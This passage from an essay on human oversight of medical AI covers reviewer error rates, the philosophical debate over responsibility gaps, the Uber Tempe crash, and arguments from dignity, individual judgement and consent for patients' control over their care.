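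If these physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and the AI as they had used it. The physicians' plans and the AI's recommendations therefore each contained useful steps that the other lacked. The scoring may favour AI somewhat, because language models generated the list of possible actions that the experts rated, and a thorough list of steps scores better than the brief note a busy doctor might write. But this is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the physicians left out steps that specialists considered appropriate.

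Wu and colleagues also had AI models review one another's plans. The reviews helped when a strong model made the final revision, and teams of models from different companies did better than one company's models reviewing their own work. The formula applies to any reviewer, human or AI, and a reviewer is more likely to catch the system's errors if its own errors are different.

### Where doctors and AI have done better together

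The strongest evidence for combining clinicians with AI comes from screening. Sánchez reviews MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and their reading workload was 44 per cent lower. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common, at 1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76, so the lighter workload did not lead to more missed disease. In a randomised trial of colonoscopy, doctors found an adenoma in 54.8 per cent of patients with AI, compared with 40.4 per cent without it.

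Sánchez proposes that AI helps in these tasks because the doctor can look at the particular spot it points to, whereas checking a diagnosis can take as much reasoning as making one. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly, and radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues could look at the image too. Neither screening trial had a group in which the AI worked alone. The trials show that adding AI to doctors' work can improve care, but they did not test the safety argument's claim that adding doctors to the AI's work makes it safer.

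Some evidence also suggests that doctors in ordinary practice do not simply copy AI output. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessments with those of doctors who did not. A statistical classifier could barely tell the notes apart, and there were no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment. The study does not show how the doctors would have responded to a wrong assessment. Evidence from ordinary practice is scarce. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised studies have used fixed written cases or structured tasks, in which a doctor cannot question or examine the patient. Clinicians in real consultations have more ways to discover an error but less time to look for one.

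Review can reduce errors when an AI malfunctions, which its defenders might call its main value, but it can also add errors when the AI is working normally. Suppose, again for illustration, that an AI errs in 5 per cent of cases normally and 50 per cent when it malfunctions, and that the reviewer corrects 40 per cent of errors and overturns 5 per cent of correct outputs. Review then raises the error rate from 5 to 7.75 per cent in normal operation and lowers it from 50 to 32.5 per cent during a malfunction. Over time, it reduces errors only if the system is malfunctioning in more than about 14 per cent of cases, which is a lot for a system still in use. Review is much more useful if reviewers grow more alert as the AI deteriorates, or if one of them has the system switched off. Most of the participants in the heart-sound trial did not notice the decline, so a hospital would be unwise to rely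 on reviewers to notice a malfunction without monitoring the system in other ways.

A hospital could measure how well its staff catch errors in AI advice. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes exercises that test whether people recognise mistakes in AI-generated advice, much as a fire drill tests an evacuation. Such a drill would estimate $c$. The hospital would also need to count how often staff reject correct advice, because a department could do well in the drill by distrusting everything.

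## The argument that someone must be responsible

Even if a human reviewer does little to reduce errors, people may still want one so that somebody answers for the errors that remain. This argument for human control concerns responsibility rather than safety:

1. It is fair to blame people for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. Machines that learn do things that nobody controls or can foresee.
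3. So they sometimes cause harm for which we cannot fairly blame anyone.
4. It is unacceptable to use machines that cause such harm.
5. If a human stays in control, there is always someone we can fairly blame.
6. So a human must stay in control.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that autonomous machines leave nobody to blame, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that this is unacceptable in war. Neither thinks human supervision would solve the problem for long. Matthias discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available, and points out that if an expert were there to check its work, nobody would need the program. Sparrow accepts that human approval of each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects armies to stop requiring it because combat is becoming too fast for people and an enemy can jam the link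 to the operator. He concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons.

### How a machine could leave nobody to blame

According to Matthias, the manual for an ordinary machine describes what the machine will do, and the operator accepts responsibility by using it as described. You are to blame if you burn down your house with a candle, but the manufacturer is to blame if the candle explodes. A machine that learns, however, can change its behaviour after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that records what each kind of terrain looks like and how hard it was to cross, then uses these records to choose a route. The rover drives into a hole. The operator did not steer it there, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the rover gathered the decisive data on Mars.

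The cancer program is a harder case for Matthias. Its designers made sure it would rarely miss a cancer, which meant more false alarms. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame them for a false alarm because they did the best they could. But they knew false alarms would occur and chose to accept them. Matthias replies to this kind of point in a footnote, saying that a statistical fact about a machine's performance does not rule out errors and so does not help determine responsibility.

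Sparrow's example is an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets, and if it learns from experience, blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander accepted a risk, as when firing artillery that may land off target, but Sparrow thinks this comparison fails once the weapon really chooses its own targets. We cannot blame the aircraft either, because punishment requires something that can suffer. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too immature to be responsible themselves.

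### Critics who deny the gap

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, disputes the claim that commanders lack control. On his definition, a person controls whether an outcome $x$ occurs if they can give some order $O$ such that

$$O \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; x, \qquad \neg O \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; \neg x$$

where the boxed arrow again means "if this were the case, then that would be the case", here in all relevantly similar situations. Suppose a commander sends out a drone that mistakes surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets. The commander did not control whether it bombed those particular soldiers, because in a similar situation it might have identified them correctly. But now let $x$ be the existence of a risk that the drone bombs people it should not. The risk exists if the commander sends the drone, and does not exist otherwise. The commander therefore controls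 the risk, and Himmelreich argues that this is enough to ground their responsibility in part.

This is a good answer to Matthias's footnote, since statistics are what a person needs to decide whether to impose a risk. Himmelreich accepts two limits to it. Responsibility of this kind may amount to a duty to explain and perhaps apologise, rather than blame for the deaths. The commander must also have had a real choice about using the drone. In a hospital, the managers who adopted a diagnostic AI would control the risk, but a junior doctor who has to use it might not.

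Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks when such gaps are supposed to occur. He imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle whose behaviour she cannot predict and makes no effort to reduce the risks. When it injures bystanders, she is plainly to blame, so a gap can occur only when nobody was careless or malicious. Königs then challenges those who believe in gaps to describe conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but is excused because the machine is autonomous.

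Medicine might supply a case that comes close. Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic program properly, monitors it and uses it only within its limits. One day it misses a tumour so obvious that a radiologist would have been negligent to miss it. Nobody was careless, but the case meets Himmelreich's definition of a gap, which requires that a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. Königs objects that this comparison depends on details the definition leaves open, but here they seem clear enough. Even so, the gap is narrow, and the case looks much like an accident with well-maintained equipment.

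Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, conclude that there are no responsibility gaps. They argue that either a harm is blameless or the blame falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers or regulators, and that the important question is whether the machine's risk is morally acceptable. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that responsibility is a flexible practice, so we can hold designers and users to account afterwards and correct the machine for the future. *Mele's Digital Zygote* (2025) replies that debugging a neural network does not stop developers from releasing unsafe products, and that penalties for designers are difficult to match to the harm their networks cause.

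*Find the Gap* (2024) questions the premise that blame requires control and foresight. People constantly act without full knowledge or control, and we still hold one another responsible. This suggests that the conditions for blame are looser than Matthias supposed, but it does not show that someone meets them every time a machine causes harm.

### Whether a gap would be unacceptable

Sparrow finds a responsibility gap unacceptable for a reason specific to war. He argues that we treat enemies like vermin if nobody takes responsibility for killing them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided to kill them and why. He accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is responsible, but he objects to weapons that typically cause such deaths.

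Sparrow's argument does not easily apply to hospitals, because a missed diagnosis is not a decision to kill, and medicine already tolerates some harm without blame. A patient may react badly to a drug that a company tested and a doctor prescribed with proper care. New Zealand's accident compensation scheme pays for many treatment injuries without requiring patients to prove that anyone was at fault.

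Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. A doctor with two dying patients and time to save only one cannot meet both obligations, and either choice leaves a moral stain. People cope by persuading themselves that there was no real conflict, by passing the decision to someone else or by deciding and living with the result. Passing the decision to another person only moves the burden, whereas a machine does not suffer from it. Danaher claims only that this is sometimes a good reason to let a machine decide, and concedes that some systems make the burden heavier. For example, whoever writes a triage program's rule for ranking patients faces the tragic choice in advance, for many patients at once.

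Königs also thinks that gaps, if they exist, are not much of a problem. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), replies that it makes no sense to speak of a responsibility gap that leaves people unmoved. Königs had already allowed for this objection, writing that if "gap" means a *problematic* absence of responsibility, his claim is that there are no gaps. The dispute is therefore partly about what "gap" means, and it is more useful to ask what exactly would be missing.

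### Blame, answers, punishment and money

An injured patient may want someone to blame, an explanation, a prosecution or money. Each requires something different from other people, and autonomous machines threaten some of these aims more than others.

| Kind of responsibility | What it usually requires | Whether a learning machine threatens it |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | Malice, or a failure to take reasonable care | Only where everyone took reasonable care |
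| Answerability | A role that entitles others to demand reasons | Partly: someone can explain why they used the machine, but perhaps not why it erred |
| Criminal liability | Knowledge, intention or serious negligence | Yes, more than blame |
| Civil liability for negligence | A breach of a duty of care that caused the injury | Partly: fault and causation may be hard to prove |
| Duty to compensate | A law, contract or insurance policy that names who pays | No, if a legislature or insurer arranges it |

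The gap is widest in criminal law. Human Rights Watch (2015) argued that prosecutors could convict the operator of a fully autonomous weapon only in rare cases, such as when the operator intended to use it for a crime. Punishing a programmer or manufacturer would usually be unreasonable because they might not have foreseen what the weapon did.

Compensation is the easiest part to secure. Under strict liability, a company must pay for certain harms even if nobody proves it was careless. Strict liability requires only a simple causal form of control, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note. The European Union's revised product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes its manufacturer strictly liable for defects. Member states must apply the directive from 9 December 2026. The patient still has to prove a defect, though courts may presume one when the technology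 makes proof excessively difficult. Insurance can cover harms even when there is no defect. Matthias mentioned insurance and taxation as ways societies already share the cost of blameless accidents.

Money does not give the patient an explanation, so some philosophers propose that people take responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens (2015) suggested that a commander could agree beforehand to accept blame and punishment for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Kiener (2022) rejects this but argues that people can make themselves *answerable* for harm caused by AI, before or after it occurs. Agreeing to accept punishment does not make a person guilty, but someone who agrees to investigate, explain and apologise takes on duties they can fulfil without being at fault. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener goes further and argues that the usual problem is that many people are responsible,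 not that no one is.

*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* similarly proposes that the designers and users of medical AI take responsibility together. It also warns that refusing such systems has a downside, because the better an AI performs, the stronger a clinician's moral reason to defer to it. A hospital that took responsibility in this way could explain why it bought a program, how it tested it and what it will change, but it might not be able to explain why the program missed a particular tumour.

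### The moral crumple zone

People may want someone to blame even if nobody deserves it. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), participants in the United States, Japan and Germany judged a version of Sparrow's bombing case. They were fairly willing to hold the weapon responsible and partly excused the humans involved. But courts cannot punish a weapon, so pressure to punish someone may fall on the person most closely involved.

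The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and this person takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include Air France 447 and the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators at the plant believed that a valve had closed because of a light on their panel, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the valve was stuck open.

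Elish objects to the remedy. A supervisor with little control does not meet the argument's own condition for fair blame, so naming one does not close the gap. Naming one also gives an institution less reason to improve its system. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, describe how a law can encourage this. The European Union's proposed AI liability directive, since withdrawn by the European Commission, excluded systems in which a human played a role. They argue that this gave companies an incentive to describe a system as having a "human in the loop" without saying what the human did.

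### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted to drive itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. According to the 2019 report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and each time it discarded the record of her movements, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path.

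The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting, in case of a false alarm, so it warned Vasquez with 0.2 seconds left. Uber had also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever its software was driving.

Vasquez could have braked or steered at any time. The NTSB found that she had been looking down at her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. It concluded that if she had been watching the road, she would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her less hard. She therefore had real control and failed to use it. But a driver who relied on the car's warning would have had no chance to react.

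The NTSB gave Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had not adequately assessed risks, supervised its drivers or guarded against their becoming complacent. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Managers could watch recordings of the drivers but rarely did so. The NTSB also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing.

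Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. In March 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part, because some of the blame was fair. Both she and the company's managers had taken risks they could have foreseen, so the crash left no responsibility gap, and Kiener's "abundance" describes it better. Herzberg's family received compensation and the NTSB obtained a public explanation, but the only criminal penalty fell on Vasquez, who could not change the software, staffing or monitoring.

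### The clinician who signs

A clinician who signs off on an AI's mistake often has less control than Vasquez had, and the signature alone doesn't show who is to blame. If the mistake is obvious from reading the output and the clinician approves it unread, it is fair to blame the clinician. If the hospital allows half a minute for a check that takes five minutes, the managers who set the workload deserve much of the blame. If the AI leaves out a test that few colleagues would have thought of, there may be nobody to blame.

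Negligence law can distinguish these cases in principle. In the United States and England, a patient who sues a doctor must usually show that the doctor's care fell below a professional standard and that this caused the injury, so accepting wrong advice is not automatically negligent. But there is little case law on medical AI. When Michelle Mello and Neel Guha reviewed the subject in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024, they had to reason largely from cases about older software.

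The law may also influence how clinicians check an AI's advice. In 2019, Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued that US law encouraged doctors to use AI only to confirm decisions they would have made anyway, because a doctor who departs from standard care on an AI's advice risks liability if the patient is harmed. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. Nearly three-quarters sided with the patient if an AI had flagged the bleed, compared with just over half if the radiologist had not used AI and about half if the AI had missed it too. Real jurors hear more evidence and deliberate together, but if they react the same way, radiologists will be safer in court when they agree with the AI, and those who agree for that reason will be poor at catching its errors.

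### Comparison with supervising a nurse practitioner

Doctors already take responsibility for work they do not do themselves. In the United States, many supervise nurse practitioners, who examine patients, diagnose and prescribe. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, model the supervision of a Google system called AMIE on this arrangement. AMIE interviews the patient without giving individual medical advice, then writes a note and a draft message with a diagnosis and plan. A doctor can read the transcript, edit the note, and either approve the message or arrange a further consultation. In 60 simulated scenarios, decisions were better when AMIE conducted the interviews than when nurse practitioners, physician assistants or doctors did so under the same restrictions. Vedadi and colleagues caution that the study probably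 underestimates the clinicians, who were not used to these restrictions.

The AMIE paper states that the doctor "retains accountability" for the decision, as when supervising a nurse practitioner. It also acknowledges that supervision of nurse practitioners has no standard protocol and varies between places, so the comparison offers little guidance on how much checking is enough. The paper illustrates the doctor's screen with a real AMIE note that does not mention that the patient might need to go into hospital. Under the paper's scoring, this omission falls short of the standard of care. A doctor who approved the note would be accountable for the omission, even though nothing on the screen pointed it out.

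A nurse practitioner also carries part of the responsibility. They hold a licence, owe patients their own duty of care, and can be sued or lose the licence. We normally blame a supervising doctor for delegating unsuitable work, being unavailable or ignoring signs of trouble, but not for every mistake the nurse practitioner makes. AMIE can produce reasons for a diagnosis but cannot bear any blame. If the same phrase, "retains accountability", is applied to a doctor supervising AMIE, the doctor takes on the share a nurse practitioner would have carried as well as their own. It would be fairer for Google or the hospital to take that extra share, since they can test the system across many patients and change it.

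### The version that survives

The original argument does not establish that a human must approve each decision. Blame gaps are rarer than Matthias and Sparrow thought, medicine can tolerate some of them, and a supervisor who cannot detect an error does not close them. A more modest argument avoids these objections:

1. People who choose to build, adopt or keep using a machine control the risk that it imposes on others.
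2. They owe those others reasonable care, and an explanation and compensation if the machine injures them.
3. They can meet these duties only if they can monitor the machine, and restrict or withdraw it when it performs badly.
4. So nobody should use such a machine unless identifiable people have these powers and someone has a legal duty to pay for the harm.

This argument supports having a human in command and places most of the responsibility on developers and institutions. Responsibility is a good reason to require a clinician's signature only if the clinician has the time, information and authority to refuse to sign.

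## Dignity, consent and the patient's own control

In the arguments from safety and responsibility, patients matter mainly because errors can injure them. Bioethicists add that control matters to patients themselves, who have an interest in who decides what happens to their bodies and in knowing how the decision was made.

Writers on meaningful human control in medicine have paid little attention to patients' own control. For their review *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health*, Eva Maria Hille, Patrik Hummel and Matthias Braun found 42 health-related records that used the concept, the latest from 2021. In 28 of them, the discussion of it took up only one or two paragraphs. They then coded 168 passages for who was supposed to be in control. They counted clinicians 25 times, patients five times and designers four times, and most passages named nobody. With an insulin pump, however, the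 patient intervenes most often.

### Three arguments

The first argument appeals to dignity:

1. Some medical decisions determine whether a person lives, or what kind of life they can lead.
2. Respect for that person requires that whoever makes the decision can grasp what it means for them.
3. An AI system cannot grasp this, because it has no experience of pain, illness or loss.
4. So a human must make these decisions.

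The Catholic Church defends a version of this argument. On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI researchers at a meeting of the Pontifical Academy for Life that machines have no body and feel neither joy nor pain. He said people must never delegate certain decisions, and that decisions affecting life, freedom and the use of force must remain under effective, informed and responsible human oversight. His examples were target lists and border databases. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a doctrinal note on AI, applies the idea to medicine and says treatment decisions "must always remain with the human person".

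Requiring human oversight of a decision is different from forbidding its delegation. A doctor who lets an AI system adjust a patient's drugs and watches for errors is overseeing the decisions but has also delegated them. Leo's sentence about oversight seems to allow this, whereas *Antiqua et nova* seems to forbid it. Read literally, the Vatican's rule would also forbid an insulin pump from choosing a dose at night, which can hardly be the intention. The first premise avoids this result by covering only the gravest decisions, but someone then has to specify which decisions those are.

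The second premise is also open to doubt. In 2020, hospitals in Pennsylvania used a weighted lottery to allocate remdesivir, a COVID-19 drug in short supply. A lottery picks patients without any understanding of them, yet many people would regard it as a respectful way to choose between equal claims. It seems respectful because people who understood the stakes chose the method and were willing to defend it. If so, dignity requires human judgement about how to decide, but not necessarily in every decision.

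A second argument appeals to individual judgement:

1. A rule or a trained model responds only to the information it has about a patient.
2. Sometimes a fact outside that information should change the treatment.
3. A clinician who knows the patient can notice such a fact.
4. So a clinician must be able to depart from the machine's recommendation.

Khan and Ewuoso (2024), in *Epistemic (in)justice, social identity and the Black Box problem in patient care*, give the example of an AI system that recommends a blood transfusion for anaemia. The recommendation may be medically sound but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness, whose faith forbids transfusions. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), the legal scholar Nicholson Price notes that regulators or accreditation bodies can do some of the checking centrally and each hospital must do some locally, but much is left to the clinician in the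 room, who presumably knows the patient. Price thinks the current system relies too heavily on this clinician, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026).

The psychologist Paul Meehl described the difficulty with this argument in 1954. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but you know that he has just broken his leg. You should ignore the formula. Meehl worried that experts see such exceptions where there are none. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues compared expert judgement with formulas in 136 studies of health and behaviour. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and the experts in only 6 to 16 per cent. Most of those formulas were much cruder than current AI.

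The argument therefore supports letting clinicians make exceptions, but not routinely. A hospital could ask clinicians to record which fact the machine lacked, and later check whether their exceptions helped. The transfusion example also suggests that the third premise is about the wrong person, because the patient knows about their own faith before any clinician does. An AI system that interviews patients could ask about it. Facts that nobody thought to ask about are harder to plan for, and in such cases the patient needs a way to object as much as the clinician does.

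The third argument appeals to consent:

1. Outside emergencies, clinicians may treat a competent adult only with that person's valid consent.
2. Consent is valid only if the patient understands the facts that are likely to matter to their choice.
3. The division of control between clinician and machine is one of those facts.
4. So a patient can validly agree to treatment only if they understand who or what will control it.

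This argument requires disclosure but not human control, since a patient could in principle agree to a treatment that no human supervises.

Khan and Ewuoso argue that if nobody can explain how an AI system reached its recommendation, the clinician cannot pass on an explanation, so the patient cannot make an informed decision. This seems too strong. Scientists still do not fully understand how general anaesthetics cause unconsciousness, but patients consent to them because anaesthetists know the risks and can explain who will be monitoring them. It would be a more serious obstacle to consent if the clinician did not know how often an AI system fails in similar patients than if the clinician could not explain how it works.

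Consent has limits even when the explanation is good. A legal scholar at Bar-Ilan University, introducing an article written with Tamar Tavory, points out that patients are often anxious, confused, impaired or dependent on professional judgement. Such patients may sign whatever the doctor recommends, so disclosure cannot replace making the treatment safe beforehand.

### A robot that performs one step

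Suppose a surgical robot stitches two sections of bowel together by itself, along a line the surgeon has marked. The patient is unconscious, so any control they have must come before the operation.

The dignity argument gives little reason to object to the robot, because the patient and surgeon have already made the grave decision, which is whether to operate. The individual-judgement argument matters more. The robot may meet scar tissue or bleeding that its designers did not anticipate, so the surgeon needs to be able to stop it. Under the consent argument, the surgeon must tell the patient in advance that a machine will place the stitches and that a person can intervene. Fanny Ficuciello and colleagues, whom Hille, Hummel and Braun quote, argue that patients may need to know about the surgeon's power to override the robot in order to judge the risk, especially while a robot is new and there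 are few statistics on how it behaves. They also accept that surgeons may sometimes have to give up meaningful control in an emergency, when the robot's unsupervised action is the patient's best chance.

Patients seem more willing to let a robot control surgical instruments than make serious decisions. Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026), in *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, interviewed 50 people who had undergone surgery at a medical centre in Tennessee. Of these, 56 per cent were "quite a bit" or "extremely" willing to have a semi-autonomous robot take part in their operation. This fell to 43 per cent (46 in the abstract) if the robot controlled the instruments, and to 14 per cent if it controlled decisions that could leave them disabled. Nearly all wanted the surgeon to keep a high level of control over everything. One man said that some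 people choose a surgeon for the choices that surgeon makes, so they should know if a machine will make some of them.

About a third of the patients supported giving the robot a high level of control over "considering patient preferences". This fits poorly with the dignity argument, since one might expect patients to reserve that task for a human, but they may have understood the phrase in different ways. Fewer than one in ten of the people the researchers contacted took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the technology.

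Many patients also misjudge what surgical robots do. Watkins, Skaggs and Mikhail surveyed 116 spine patients in Los Angeles for *Patient perception of robotic-assisted spine surgery* (2026). Sixty-nine per cent thought that a robot could perform most or all of the surgery, although robots in spine surgery mainly help surgeons to plan and to position screws. The question was about what a robot *can* do, so some respondents may have been thinking of future machines. But of the 15 patients who had already had robot-assisted operations, three had missed or forgotten a basic fact about their own treatment, as they were unsure whether their surgeon had used a robot.

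*Humanization of Surgical Care in the Robotic Age* (2026) recommends telling patients that surgical robots are instruments under the surgeon's control. This is accurate for most robots now in use, but it would mislead the patient with the bowel operation, who needs a description of the robot being used and of what the surgeon will be doing while it works.

### Triage when there is not enough care

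*Cautious optimism* (Townsend, Hodge and colleagues, 2025) describes DAISY, a prototype system for emergency department triage that is on trial at a hospital in Scarborough, England. Patients enter their symptoms and history on a tablet, and connected devices measure vital signs such as temperature and blood pressure. DAISY then suggests possible conditions, tests and referrals, which a practitioner approves, amends or rejects.

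In ordinary triage, a mistake usually means a longer wait. The moral problem is more severe when two patients need a ventilator and the hospital has only one. Consent does little to help here, because the hospital doesn't need a patient's agreement to rank them second, and the patient's refusal would not give the hospital a second ventilator.

The individual-judgement argument can also count against human discretion. A doctor who makes an exception to give one patient a ventilator takes it from someone else, perhaps on another ward. Such exceptions may favour patients with persuasive relatives, whereas a fixed rule protects people who have nobody to speak for them.

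Dignity is a better reason for human involvement in this case. A patient who is refused the ventilator, or the patient's family, can reasonably expect to hear the decision from someone who understands what the refusal means, can explain the rule and will look into a possible mistake. But the person who tells them does not have to calculate the ranking.

*Antiqua et nova* objects in particular to using AI to decide who receives treatment mainly on economic grounds or by measures of efficiency. The objection is to the criterion, so it would apply equally to a human administrator who used it. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed the harm such a criterion can do in a study of a program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program used each patient's predicted cost as a proxy for how ill they were. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than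 on equally ill white patients, the program underestimated Black patients' needs. Correcting this would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those who received extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

As with the sepsis model, a doctor seeing one patient at a time would probably not have noticed the pattern, so choosing a better measure of need would have helped more than putting a human in the loop.

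The speed of AI decisions is another worry. In an interview in the Catholic Review, a speaker named Daly describes reports that insurers use AI to deny hundreds of claims at once, whereas a human reviewer would have to spend time on each case and see its nuances. A hurried reviewer may see very few of them, but a company that needs a person's time for each refusal still has some reason to refuse fewer people.

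### A patient who prefers the machine

Some patients would rather have less human involvement. Watkins and colleagues asked respondents to choose between identical operations, with or without a robot, by surgeons they trusted. Sixteen per cent preferred the robot, 11 per cent preferred to do without it and 73 per cent had no preference. Embarrassment may also lead some people to prefer a machine. In 2014, Gale Lucas and colleagues found that people answering a virtual interviewer's questions about their health were less afraid to disclose things when they believed that a computer, rather than a person, was running the interviewer.

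If consent matters because patients have authority over their own bodies, it should also let them choose to rely on a machine. Suppose a woman learns that an AI system reads scans like hers more accurately than the available radiologists, and that they sometimes overrule it when it is right. She asks the hospital to act on the AI's reading alone. A rule that a human must make treatment decisions does not clearly forbid this, because she is human too, and she understands what is at stake for her better than any radiologist could.

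A patient's choice between an AI system and a doctor has to be a real one. If the AI is available today and the doctor in eight months, choosing the AI does not show that the patient prefers it. Also, if enough patients choose the AI, the hospital may employ fewer radiologists, and patients who want a human may no longer find one. A hospital that respects both groups would make human review available and let informed patients decline it, at least where a mistake would harm only them.

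Most people seem to want a human involved in their medical care. In a Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 US adults in December 2022, 60 per cent said they would be uncomfortable if their healthcare provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. That figure may have changed, since AI is now much better and many more people have used it. But *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* (2026) reports that patients often want a physician's oversight before they will trust an AI system.

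Townsend and colleagues looked for people whom surveys may miss. Of their 20 British participants, 17 identified with at least one minority or marginalised group. They were cautiously optimistic about medical AI, but all had concerns, including loss of autonomy, bias and more alienating care. They thought regulators were mainly responsible for preventing such harm, so patients who want human control do not necessarily want their doctor to provide it. Twenty interviews cannot show how common any of these views are.

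### Bias, delay and absent doctors

Requiring a human decision-maker can make care worse, because clinicians can be careless or prejudiced, though people who defend human judgement tend to imagine a thoughtful one. In a 2016 study, Kelly Hoffman and colleagues asked white medical students and junior doctors in the United States about supposed biological differences between Black and white people. About half endorsed at least one false belief, such as that Black people have thicker skin. Participants who held such beliefs rated a Black patient's pain lower in written cases and recommended less accurate treatment. A person who can grasp another's suffering may still fail to do so, which weakens the dignity argument wherever the decision-maker is rushed or biased.

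Waiting for a human can also be fatal. An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart and delivers a shock if it detects a dangerous rhythm. The chance of surviving a cardiac arrest falls by roughly 7 to 10 per cent with each minute without a shock or resuscitation, so a cardiologist could not approve each shock in time. The device makes this life-or-death decision in seconds, and few people consider this an affront to the patient's dignity.

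The patient nevertheless controls whether the defibrillator can act at all, and gives up control only over when it acts. They agree to it before the operation, and they can have it switched off, as some people do near the end of life to avoid painful shocks. In a 2010 consensus statement, the Heart Rhythm Society, a professional body of heart specialists, affirmed that doctors may legally and ethically honour such a request.

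*Balancing Innovation and Control* (2025), an article on the European Union's AI Act, proposes that the amount of human oversight should depend on how much harm a patient could suffer. The defibrillator fits this proposal poorly because the potential harm is very great, yet requiring human approval would kill people. Regulators would also have to consider how much time there is for a decision and whether a human would make a better one.

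The objection is most serious where there is no doctor. In *Who's really in the loop?*, a *Lancet* Viewpoint of June 2026, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that clinicians in many poorer countries have enormous numbers of patients and little time (summarised in Pakenham-Walsh, 2026). They think oversight that requires a human to be always available is unrealistic in such places and may be more dangerous than the alternative. If a clinic has an AI system but nobody qualified to approve its advice, a strict approval rule leaves the patient with nothing. Leo made a related point in his October address when he said that justice includes access to the benefits of innovation, such as care.

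Yet participants in *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2026), a qualitative study of people who work on AI in poorer countries, considered human review essential, partly because developers often train models on data from richer countries. One described a model with 99 per cent accuracy that was of little practical use. They worry about whether a system works locally, which a specialist could test before a clinic adopts it and at intervals afterwards. A clinic without a doctor could not approve each case, but it might well be able to get this kind of review from elsewhere.

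The World Health Organization (WHO) leaves some room for such an arrangement, even though, as BMJ reports, it recommends clinician approval. The first of six principles in its 2021 guidance on AI for health is to protect human autonomy, meaning that humans should remain in control of healthcare systems and medical decisions. But the guidance also endorses a "human warranty", in which patients and clinicians help to evaluate a system during its development and use. Where the choice is between a tested AI system and no care at all, the warranty should take priority over clinician approval.

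### Before, during and after treatment

Hille, Hummel and Braun offer a framework that includes patients outside the moment of decision. It distinguishes between enabling, exercising and evaluating control. Designers enable control when they build in a way to reject the system's advice, and legislators do so when they require one. Clinicians and patients exercise control when they approve, steer or stop a system. People evaluate control when they later check whether those involved really had it, and their findings should lead to changes in the design and the rules.

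With DAISY, for example, the designers enable control by letting the practitioner amend or reject the findings, and the practitioner exercises it. To evaluate that control, someone would have to find out how often practitioners reject a finding, whether they had time to consider it, and whether patients could correct what the tablet recorded about them. Earlier writers said little about who should do this. Hille and colleagues found government authorities named as evaluators only twice, and they note that Ficuciello's team discussed evaluating surgeons' control without saying who should do it.

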